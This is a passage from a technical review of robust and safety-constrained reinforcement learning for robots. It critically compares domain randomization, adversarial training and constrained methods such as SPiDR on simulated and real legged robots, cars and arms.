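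*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this pattern. Training randomized the simulator around an accurate model, varying mass by 5%, thrust, drag and inertia by 10%, and delay more widely, from 0 to 40 milliseconds. The policies then flew real drones without further training.

Measurement has weaknesses that randomization doesn't share. It can only adjust parameters that the simulator contains, so fitting could not have added the tendons missing from OpenAI's simulated hand. It also describes the robot only as it was on the day of the recording. For a walking robot carrying a 15-kilogram load, *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts the policy inside a neural network that has learned the robot's dynamics, instead of widening the training range to include such loads. The learned model can also be wrong. In one example, it predicted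 steady walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the physics simulator used as ground truth.

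## Worst-case training on real legged robots

A worst-case method that beats a nominal policy on a real robot may still do no better than plain randomization, and not every hardware study compares it with both. In a 2022 test on a four-legged robot, a worst-case method clearly beat nominal training but lost to domain randomization at walking. In a 2025 test on a humanoid, a policy trained against an adversary crossed real terrain more reliably than one trained on random disturbances of the same size.

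### A penalty instead of an adversary

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, added worst-case training to SAC without a second network. Suppose a simulator has parameters $w$ with nominal values $\bar w$, and let $F(w)$ be the expected value of the next state. A worst-case learner needs the lowest $F(w)$ within a distance $\alpha$ of $\bar w$. For small changes $\tilde w$, $F$ is nearly linear, so the minimum has a simple form:

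$$\min_{\|\tilde w\| \le \alpha} F(\bar w + \tilde w) \;\approx\; F(\bar w) - \alpha\,\|\nabla F(\bar w)\|.$$

The most harmful change points directly against the gradient, so the learner can subtract a penalty instead of searching for the worst parameters. Suppose $w$ holds the friction in two directions, and the value changes by 8 per unit of one and 6 per unit of the other. The gradient has length 10, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the penalty is 1. Actions whose outcome depends heavily on the exact friction therefore become less attractive. (The paper's own formula computes a separate length for each possible next state and adds them up. That allows different parameters for different outcomes, so its penalty is at least as large.)

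The set here is a circle, which allows the same maximum change in each parameter. The adversarial version scales each axis by that parameter's share of the gradient, 0.8 and 0.6 in the example. This reduces the maximum changes to 0.08 and 0.06, and the penalty falls to 0.73. A parameter with no effect on the value cannot change. The algorithm uses the current value function to recalculate the shape for every transition, so the set changes as the learner improves.

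However, SAC has no formula for the simulator's physics, so Zhang, Wang and Boedecker put a Gaussian distribution around each recorded next state and treated its centre as the parameter. The method guards against small displacements of the next state, much like a Wasserstein set, without using mass or friction. The researchers increased the penalty until performance in the nominal simulator dropped. This tuning requires no information about the test environment.

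The hardware test used the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. The nominal simulator modeled the robot with a mass of 12 kilograms and no sensor delay. For the real robot, the paper lists a mass of 10 to 14 kilograms, motor strength within 20% of the default and a delay of up to 40 milliseconds. Each policy ran for 50 episodes of about half a minute, and its score was the 10th percentile of the returns, roughly the return of its fifth-worst episode.

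| Task | Plain SAC | SAC with the adversarial penalty | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Failed to stand up | Stood about as well as in simulation | No better than the penalty |
| Walking | Hardly moved its legs | Moved all its legs, but did much worse than in simulation | Best of the three |

Training with the penalty included nothing like a delayed sensor reading, so its gain over plain SAC is some evidence that the benefit transfers to kinds of shift not seen in training, at least for standing. Domain randomization used the same ranges in training as those listed for the real robot, including the delay, which may explain its lead at walking.

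Plain SAC was also a weak baseline. Its inputs did not include an estimate of the body's forward and sideways velocity, and Xie and colleagues had found on another Unitree robot that removing this estimate could make a policy fall. The hardware test also left out a simpler penalty on the size of the value network's weights, which had tied with the adversarial penalty for the best average rank on a running quadruped in simulation. The adversarial penalty may therefore have helped on the A1 because it smoothed the value function, regardless of the shape of the uncertainty set.

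### A limit on the loss per newton

Pushing a simulated robot at random is a common form of domain randomization. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, argued that random pushes are too hard early in training and too easy later, partly because they ignore what the robot is doing. They trained a second network to choose the force at each time step from the robot's current state. To keep the two networks from destabilizing each other, they used an idea from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that limits the error a disturbance can cause relative to the disturbance's size.

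Let $C(s)$ be the shortfall between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot earns, and let $d(s)$ be the force. The constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(s) - \eta\,\|d(s)\|\big] < 0.$$

If $\eta$ were 0.01, a steady push of 50 newtons could lower the robot's task reward by at most 0.5 per step on average, from a maximum of 1.5. The adversary is trained to maximize the same expression. A strong push that does little harm doesn't increase it, so the adversary learns to push when the robot is vulnerable. The controller maximizes its usual PPO objective plus a weighted term for the constraint, and the weight rises whenever the controller violates the constraint.

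In training, Long and colleagues relax the constraint by adding $V_{\text{cost}}(s) - V_{\text{cost}}(s')$, the expected future shortfall before the step minus the expected future shortfall after it. A robot that is still off balance but recovering can then satisfy the constraint.

After every training round, the algorithm moves $\eta$ a tenth of the way towards the ratio of shortfall to force that it has just measured. This means $\eta$ isn't a safety limit fixed by the designer, and the controller has to improve on its own recent performance. The paper proves a bound for policies that satisfy the relaxed constraint in every state they visit, but training enforces the constraint only on average, so the bound isn't strictly guaranteed for the trained network.

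In simulation, the comparison with randomization was fair in most respects. The baseline also used PPO, with the same terrains and the same randomized friction and joint gains. Its random pushes grew during training to 100 newtons, the same limit as the adversary's. Long and colleagues ran each test 32 times.

| Simulated test | Relation to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random forces of up to 100 N at every control step | The baseline's own training disturbance | Similar on slopes; adversarial training better on stairs and scattered blocks |
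| 150 N for half a second | Stronger than either policy had trained with | Adversarial training better, especially on stairs and blocks |
| A new adversary trained against each policy | Very similar to adversarial training | Baseline failed at the first attack; adversarially trained policy withstood many |
| Walking on the hind legs, pushes of 100 to 150 N | Two to three times the training limit of 50 N | Far fewer falls with adversarial training |

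The random-force test is the most persuasive because it favoured the baseline. The new-adversary test mainly shows that the policy learned to resist the kind of opponent it trained with. All four tests used pushes, so they provide little evidence of robustness to anything else. An adversarial policy trained without the constraint failed immediately under random forces on every terrain.

Long and colleagues report demonstrations on real robots, in which a Unitree Aliengo climbed stairs and slopes while people kicked it and pulled on its body and legs, and an A1 walking on its hind legs withstood heavy objects and pushes. Videos on the project page show robots hit by balls of 3 and 5 kilograms. These impacts probably resembled the simulated pushes, since a 5-kilogram ball that hits at 4 metres per second and stops on impact delivers as much momentum as a 100-newton push lasting 0.2 seconds.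 Having a leg dragged and walking on a greased floor were less similar to what the adversary did.

The greased-floor video compares the policy with the robot's built-in controller, which plans with a physics model. None of the reported hardware tests includes a policy trained on random pushes or a count of successes. The tests show that the policy works on a real robot, but randomized training might have produced one that worked as well.

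### Failures that random pushes miss

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used adversaries to test finished controllers. The main one, for the four-legged ANYmal robot, had been trained for robustness and used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments. It rarely failed in the field, but a learned adversary found sequences of small disturbances that made the robot fall in simulation, even on flat ground.

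The adversary could falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation, change the speed commands or apply small forces to the feet. Shi and colleagues limited each disturbance to a realistic size and rate of change. Within those limits, no single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did.

They then reproduced the failure on the real robot with false orientation readings and changed commands, but left out the forces because they could not apply them precisely enough. When the orientation error stayed within 2 degrees, both the simulated and the real robot kept walking. With errors of up to 3 degrees, both lost their balance, although the experimenters stopped the real one before it hit the ground. The robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees while it walked on a flat indoor floor, so the size of the error was realistic. A natural failure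 would also require the errors and commands to combine at the wrong moments.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such combinations. Four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials on a simpler simulated controller trained without pushes. If those random trials were independent, the controller's failure rate under random pushes is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The adversary toppled it every time with forces in the same range. A controller can therefore be almost perfectly reliable on average and still fall every time in the worst case. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 people with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded.

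Domain randomization with random pushes of up to 100 newtons increased the force an adversary needed to make Shi and colleagues' controller fall, but the adversary still succeeded within that limit. Retraining the controller against the adversary raised the required force further, particularly on uneven ground.

The competition controller continued training with the learned adversary replacing the random disturbances in 5% of cases. New adversaries then failed to topple it, in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. Its average speed error changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four simulated terrains, so the added robustness did not come from ignoring commands or walking more slowly.

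These repeat attacks closely resembled the ones used in retraining. Shi and colleagues also tested the real robot on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost its balance and the retrained one recovered. The adversary's forces on the feet were meant to imitate stumbling and slipping, so retraining had partly covered the conditions on the whiteboard. The mattress is better evidence of general transfer. However, the paper gives no trial counts for either surface, and the retrained controller had trained for longer. A comparison with a controller given the same amount of extra randomized training would have shown whether the adversary was responsible for the improvement.

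A retrained controller can remain vulnerable to attacks that the first adversary never tried. In another simulated experiment, Shi and colleagues let the adversary push sideways in only one direction and retrained the simpler controller against it. A new adversary that could push in both directions toppled the controller again, mostly with pushes from the other side. This closely resembles the wind example that Vinitsky and colleagues gave for training with a single adversary.

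### Random and chosen disturbances on a humanoid

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, compared adversarial and randomized training on a Unitree G1. A revised version, *Keep on Going*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Both methods used PPO as the base learner and could disturb the robot's sensor readings, map of the ground, motor commands, joint gains and torques by the same amounts. Domain randomization chose the disturbances at random, while adversarial training used a second network to choose them.

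Shi and colleagues had found that an adversary rewarded only for lowering the controller's reward, as in RARL, made the robot follow commands badly but didn't make it fall. The G1's adversary therefore also earned reward for making the robot fall, tilt or shake. It could choose at each step whether to attack, and received a penalty $\lambda$ each time it did. It learned not to attack on flat ground and to attack briefly as the robot approached stairs.

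Limiting the adversary's attacks seems to matter. When it attacked at every step, the policy became so cautious that it did worse than the policy trained with randomization in a simulator without disturbances. But when $\lambda$ was too high, the adversary was too inactive for the policy to learn much from it, so an intermediate value worked best.

In simulation under random disturbances, the adversarially trained policies succeeded in 97.4% of runs and the randomized ones in 94.4%. Under learned attacks, the rates were 95.7% and 0%. The large gap under attack shows that adversarial training protects against the type of opponent used in training, but it is weak evidence about performance on real terrain.

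The 2025 version reports 20 real trials on each terrain, which gives these counts:

| Terrain | Randomized training | Adversarial training | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 | p ≈ 0.03 |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 | p ≈ 0.02 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | p ≈ 0.24 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | p ≈ 0.24 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | p ≈ 0.34 |

No adversary acted on the real robot in these trials, so the test did not simply repeat the training. The two were still related, because the simulator had included slopes and stairs and the adversary had distorted the robot's map of the ground. On the real course, the randomized policy often tripped over thin ridges that the map had missed between terrain sections. Training with a badly distorted map may have taught the adversarially trained policy to rely on the map less.

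Gravel, sand and grass probably differed more from the training conditions, since the paper simulated flat ground, slopes, stairs and uneven ground. The difference on each surface is not convincing alone, but across all three the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 55 of 60 trials and the randomized one in 44 of 60 (p ≈ 0.02). This is fairly direct evidence that choosing disturbances adversarially can help on ground that neither policy was trained on.

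The conference version reports similar success rates but describes five groups of ten trials per terrain. Fifty pass-or-fail trials can only give even percentages, but half of the ten published rates are odd, including the randomized policy's 47% on stairs, so the trials or the scoring must have differed from the description. The two versions also show different slopes, 30 degrees in the first and 22 in the second, although the success rates on slopes are almost identical. The conference paper's headline improvement of 40% is relative. Averaged over the five terrains, the success rate rose from about 65% to 90%, or 25 percentage points.

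Training time could also explain some of the difference. Adversarial training started from an already trained policy, so unless the randomized policy received the same amount of further training, the comparison favoured the adversarial one. The p-values don't account for variation between training runs.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues also had the robot imitate a long dance. In the conference version, the randomized policy lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the adversarially trained one completed all 120 seconds with 32% less tracking error. In the 2025 version, the dance was 48 seconds long, and the randomized policy lasted 26 seconds while the adversarially trained one again finished. Neither paper states how many times each policy attempted the dance, so a single lucky or unlucky run could explain much of the difference.

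## Safety constraints after transfer from simulation

The terrain trials on the G1 measured whether the humanoid got across, but not how much it strained its joints. A robot can finish its task in a changed environment and still damage itself or its surroundings. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on such damage, separate from the reward. Policies often exceed that limit after transfer even when their return stays about the same.

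### Return and cost under one budget

In a constrained problem, each step produces a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever a joint comes close to its limit and 0 otherwise. Let $C(\pi;P)$ be the expected discounted sum of these costs, defined like $J(\pi;P)$ but with $c$ in place of $r$. The learner solves

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi;P_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi;P_0) \le b,$$

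where $b$ is the budget. A common way to solve it is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight for as long as the estimated cost exceeds the budget. CRPO, another common solver, switches between updates that raise return and updates that lower cost, depending on whether the policy is currently over budget.

The robust form requires the policy to stay within budget in every environment of the uncertainty set:

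$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P\in\mathcal U} J(\pi;P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U} C(\pi;P)\le b.$$

The environment where a policy earns the lowest return may not be the one where it violates safety constraints the most. For example, a heavy load may slow a robot the most, while a slippery floor causes the most collisions.

An invented example with a budget of 20 shows why return alone is a poor test of transfer:

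| | Return, normal floor | Return, slippery floor | Cost, normal floor | Cost, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 100 | 98 | 18 | 45 |
| Careful gait | 90 | 88 | 6 | 15 |

On the normal floor, constrained learning selects the fast gait because it has a higher return than the careful gait and its cost is below the budget of 20. On the slippery floor, the fast gait keeps 98% of its return, but its cost is more than twice the budget. Robust constrained learning selects the careful gait instead.

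Domain randomization usually averages the cost over its draws, just as it averages the return. If 5% of the simulated floors are slippery, the fast gait's average cost is 19.35, so it passes. (At 10% the average is 20.7, and it fails.)

The budget limits the expected cost per episode, so a single episode can exceed it. For example, if nine episodes have no collisions and zero cost, and a tenth has a cost of 190, the average is 19.

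### Perturbing the recorded next state

Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, solve the robust form with data from the nominal environment alone. Their uncertainty set uses optimal transport cost, a generalization of Wasserstein distance. For each recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, a network proposes a worse next state,

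$$\tilde s' = s + (s'-s)(1+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is a percentage change for each component of the state, held to about 2% on average. If a joint's speed rose from 1.0 to 1.5 in one step, a 2% change would make the new speed 1.49 or 1.51. One network chooses $\delta$ to lower the expected return and another chooses it to raise the expected cost. The critics learn from the altered states, but the robot never visits them during data collection.

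Because $\delta$ multiplies the recorded change, it has no effect on a component that didn't change. The set therefore excludes a sideways slide that never happens in the nominal simulator.

In the same year, James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman introduced RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), which is less strict. It draws several perturbed versions of each next state and averages their values, giving extra weight to low returns and high costs. With five draws and RobustRLlib's weighting, the worst draw should get about 46% of the weight, compared with 20% if all draws were weighted equally.

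Queeney and colleagues compared these methods on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot each walk and run. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the safety limit was 100 unsafe steps. They trained five policies per task and method, all with the same constrained learner, and then varied the physics.

| Method | Policies within budget, over all tests | Return relative to ordinary constrained learning | Cost relative to ordinary constrained learning |
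|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary that takes over 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Domain randomization, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Domain randomization had the highest return when it trained on half of the test environments, but almost a quarter of its results were over budget. When it randomized a different parameter from the one varied in the test, it was barely safer than ordinary constrained learning. The transport perturbations never used the tested parameter either, but they kept 87% of results within budget. This is one of the clearer simulated cases in which worst-case training carried over to changes it had not modeled, though training against the adversary that took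 over actions was just as safe.

On the quadruped tasks, however, the adversary's interventions produced the highest training cost of all the methods, which would matter to anyone training on a real machine.

### SPiDR's penalty for disagreement

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), short for sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization, keeps domain randomization and changes only the safety cost. It assumes that a policy is most likely to exceed its cost budget in situations where the simulator is unreliable, and that disagreement between randomized simulators identifies those situations.

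1. Draw a set of simulators with random parameters and let the policy act in each of them, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. At every step, copy the current state and action into $n$ further simulators, each with its own random parameters, and let each one predict the next state.
3. Measure how far the predictions spread. With $s'_{i,j}$ as component $j$ of the state that simulator $i$ predicts, the disagreement is
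$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$
4. Replace the cost of the step with $c(s,a)+\lambda\, v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution.
5. Train any constrained learner on these higher costs, with the original budget.

Suppose three simulators predict the next speed of a car. At low speed they predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 metres per second, and at high speed 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4. The variances are about 0.00007 and 0.107. With $\lambda = 5$, the variance adds about 0.53 to the cost of the fast step, even if the car hits nothing, and very little to the cost of the slow one. The policy can stay within budget by driving more slowly where the predictions diverge.

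On a simulated cart and pole, the disagreement grew with the strength of the push and was largest near the upright position, where small differences quickly lead to different outcomes. In tests on three simulated robots, eight simulators per step were enough to stay within budget. Even 32 slowed training only slightly because they run in parallel.

The mathematical case for the penalty starts from an upper bound on the real cost. If $P^*$ is the real environment and $P_\xi$ a simulator with random parameters $\xi$, then

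$$C(\pi;P^*) \le \mathbb E_\xi\big[C(\pi;P_\xi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[D_W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\big].$$

The last expectation averages the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states over the situations the policy visits in simulation. $L$ limits how much the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. If the learner adds enough to each step's cost to cover the second term, a policy within budget in simulation is also within budget in reality.

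Nobody can compute that distance without real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement instead. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_W(P_\xi,P^*) \le C_1\, v + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}} + \frac{C_4}{n},$$

where $C_1$ to $C_4$ are constants, apart from slowly growing logarithms of $n$. The main assumption concerns the pooled distribution, which is what one gets by drawing a simulator at random and then a next state from it. The real next-state distribution must lie within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ of this pool, and so must that of every single simulator. The proof also needs a bounded state space and a minimum spread $c_3$, so that the predictions lie at least $c_3$ from their mean on average. The minimum spread keeps $v$ from falling below $c_3^2$, so a large enough $\lambda$ can cover the other terms too.

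The KL condition fails for deterministic simulators because the divergence of a single predicted point from a continuous pool is infinite. According to As and colleagues, many real systems have process and sensor noise. Including this noise in the simulators would help. The limit $L$ is also doubtful for a robot about to tip over, because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether it falls.

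The disagreement $v$ also has practical weaknesses. Like Wasserstein distance, it depends on the units chosen for each part of the state. Because it is a variance, it also shrinks much faster than the error. In the car example, the predictions spread 40 times as widely at high speed as at low speed, but the penalty is 1,600 times as large.

### A race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The main baseline was constrained learning with domain randomization but no penalty, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect well.

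| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal without hitting three obstacles | Follow commands to walk and turn |
| Cost | Kinetic energy when the car hits an obstacle, plus 1 per step outside the arena | 1 per step with any joint in the outer quarter of its range |
| Real trials | 5 | 10 |
| Cost with SPiDR | Within budget | Within budget |
| Cost with domain randomization | Far over budget | Far over budget |
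| Return | Higher with SPiDR | About the same for both |

Domain randomization stayed within budget in simulation on both robots, so simulated tests would not have revealed the violations on hardware. On the car, it also had a lower return than SPiDR because it often overshot the goal, while SPiDR drove more slowly and did not. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward compared with simulation. The paper plots most of the costs and returns without stating their values, so the exact differences are hard to determine. There were also few trials, but domain randomization exceeded the budget by a wide margin on two very different robots.

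The Go1 result held with both SAC and PPO as the base learner. In each case, SPiDR stayed within budget, while domain randomization did so only in simulation.

RAMU did far worse on the Go1, where it followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without falling. But RAMU trained only in the nominal simulator, while SPiDR trained in randomized ones. As and colleagues suspect that this difference explains most of RAMU's failures. They note that RAMU could be combined with randomization, but they didn't test this.

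A simpler remedy, also tested on the car, was to keep ordinary domain randomization but train with a smaller cost budget. This reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the limit. With a training budget of zero, the solver could not find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A uniformly smaller budget also requires the same caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

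SPiDR had the advantage of being tuned on the test robot in these trials, although its transfer is described as zero-shot. The researchers started with a large $\lambda$ on the real robot and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the budget. They argue that a large enough initial value makes the first deployment safe, so the later trials only improve performance. That is reasonable, but someone has to judge what "large enough" means before the first trial, and the published combination of safety and return comes partly from this tuning.

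### A drawer-opening arm and a humanoid

In 2026, Chen and colleagues used RobustRLlib to compare SPiDR and RAMU with methods that have no cost limit. A different laboratory ran the tests, but they were not fully independent because Laixi Shi is an author of both papers. All five methods used PPO as the base learner and were trained and tested only in simulation, with three training seeds per task and 128 episodes per test condition.

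In one task, a Franka robot arm opened a drawer. An episode counted as a success if the drawer opened by more than 30 centimetres, and as safe if the total cost for approaching joint limits stayed below 20. Each of fourteen test conditions changed one quantity while the others varied over their training ranges.

| Quantity | Training range | Test values |
|---|---|---|
| Robot friction | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.4 and 1.8 |
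| Handle friction | 1.0 to 1.25 at rest, 1.25 to 1.5 when sliding | 0.5 and 2.0 |
| Cabinet mass, relative to normal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| Stiffness of the arm's joint control | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.75 and 1.25 |
| Damping of the arm's joint control | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.75 and 1.25 |
| Drawer damping, relative to normal | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.25 and 2.0 |
| Action delay | 0 to 33 ms | 50 and 67 ms |

All fourteen conditions were shifts in size for the methods that trained over these ranges (randomized PPO, SPiDR and a PPO version of ATLA), but shifts in kind for plain PPO and RAMU, which trained only on the nominal task.

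Randomized PPO and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84% of them and randomized PPO in 0%. Task performance alone would not have shown this difference.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SPiDR's penalty, because randomized PPO had no cost constraint. Nothing in its training discouraged it from working near its joint limits, and its score of exactly 0% suggests that it routinely did. It might well have exceeded the cost budget even without any shift. The comparison lacks a baseline of randomized PPO with the same cost budget and no penalty, which As and colleagues used on their robots. The matched training budgets also don't count SPiDR's extra simulations, which queried eight more simulators at each step.

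The 84% also needs careful interpretation, because SPiDR limits the average cost, whereas this test counts individual episodes. A policy could meet its constraint and still exceed a cost of 20 in 16% of episodes. An engineer who needs every episode to be safe would have to set a different constraint.

For the humanoid task, Chen and colleagues scored safety by how often the simulated G1 stayed upright for 20 seconds when its commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, without using a cost budget. They measured performance separately, as the return over five conditions beyond the training ranges. Three were the changes in friction, mass and delay described at the start. Of the other two, one shifted the body's centre of mass by 15 centimetres, compared with at most 10 in training, and one raised the noise in the motor torques to 20% of the motors' limit, compared with 10% in training.

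The two policies with the highest return survived the delays in only about a quarter of episodes. The text doesn't name them, but it reports that SPiDR led in both return and survival under delay, so the top two presumably earned their high returns under the other changes.

Most of the delays in the survival test were within the stated training range of 20 to 60 milliseconds, so they were hardly a shift for a policy trained on that range. Plain PPO and RAMU had not trained with delays, so for them delay was a new kind of disturbance. It is unclear whether randomized PPO had. The preprint's general description places it among the methods trained on the full ranges, but the detailed settings for the humanoid list only noisy observations and pushes. If that list is complete, delay was also new to randomized PPO, and its falls under delay would be less surprising.

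RAMU's results appear only in plots, but Chen and colleagues write that only the two methods with cost constraints did well on both measures in both tasks. By contrast, the real Go1 fell often when running RAMU. The two studies used different robots and base learners, and a simulated test can't reproduce whatever made the Go1 fall.

### When all the simulators share an error

Randomized simulators differ only in the parameters that someone chose to vary. If they all leave out the same effect, they can produce nearly the same wrong prediction. Suppose three simulators of the car leave out tyre slip, and all predict that the car will slow to 3.0 metres per second before a corner, while the real car is still moving at 3.5. The variance of their predictions is zero, so the penalty is also zero for any value of $\lambda$. The proof excludes this case by assuming a minimum spread.

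As and colleagues give an example of their own to show how domain randomization can fail. A single choice leads either to a state that earns reward and cost forever or to one that earns neither. Their formulas allow an error of any size up to a quarter, and with an error of 0.1 the probabilities of reaching the costly state are:

| | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
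| Action 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The budget allows a probability of 0.6. Domain randomization picks action 1, which earns more reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it in reality. Only action 2 is safe. Sampling more simulators won't help because they are all alike.

SPiDR's variance doesn't vanish here, since the outcome is random even within one simulator. But if the two states are one unit apart, as in the paper, the variance is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ for the unsafe action and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the safe one, so the penalty is slightly larger for the safe action. A well-chosen $\lambda$ could still rule out action 1 by penalizing both actions, but the penalty would then be a general safety margin and wouldn't detect the simulator's error.

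SPiDR can work in practice even when all its training simulators share an error. In the simulated version of the car task, every training simulator used a simplified model without tyre forces, while the test used a different kind of model, with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within budget. Ordinary domain randomization remained over budget even when As and colleagues widened its throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

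A likely reason is that the varied parameters caused the most disagreement during fast driving, when tyre forces also matter most. By slowing the car in response to that disagreement, the penalty would also have protected it from tyre effects. Five other simulated tasks fit this explanation. Each test changed at least one property that training had held fixed, such as a pole's length or a robot's torso, and SPiDR stayed within budget in all of them while domain randomization did not.

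That overlap is partly luck. The penalty would be small where it was needed if the missing effect were a patch of oil that matters at low speed, or a joint sensor that misreads in a posture where all the simulators agree. A simple way to check for this is to replay real commands in the simulators, as in system identification. If the predictions are close together but the real next state falls outside their range, the simulators share an error, and the engineer can add the missing effect or lower the budget to leave a margin. SPiDR cannot make this check by itself because it trains without data from the real robot.
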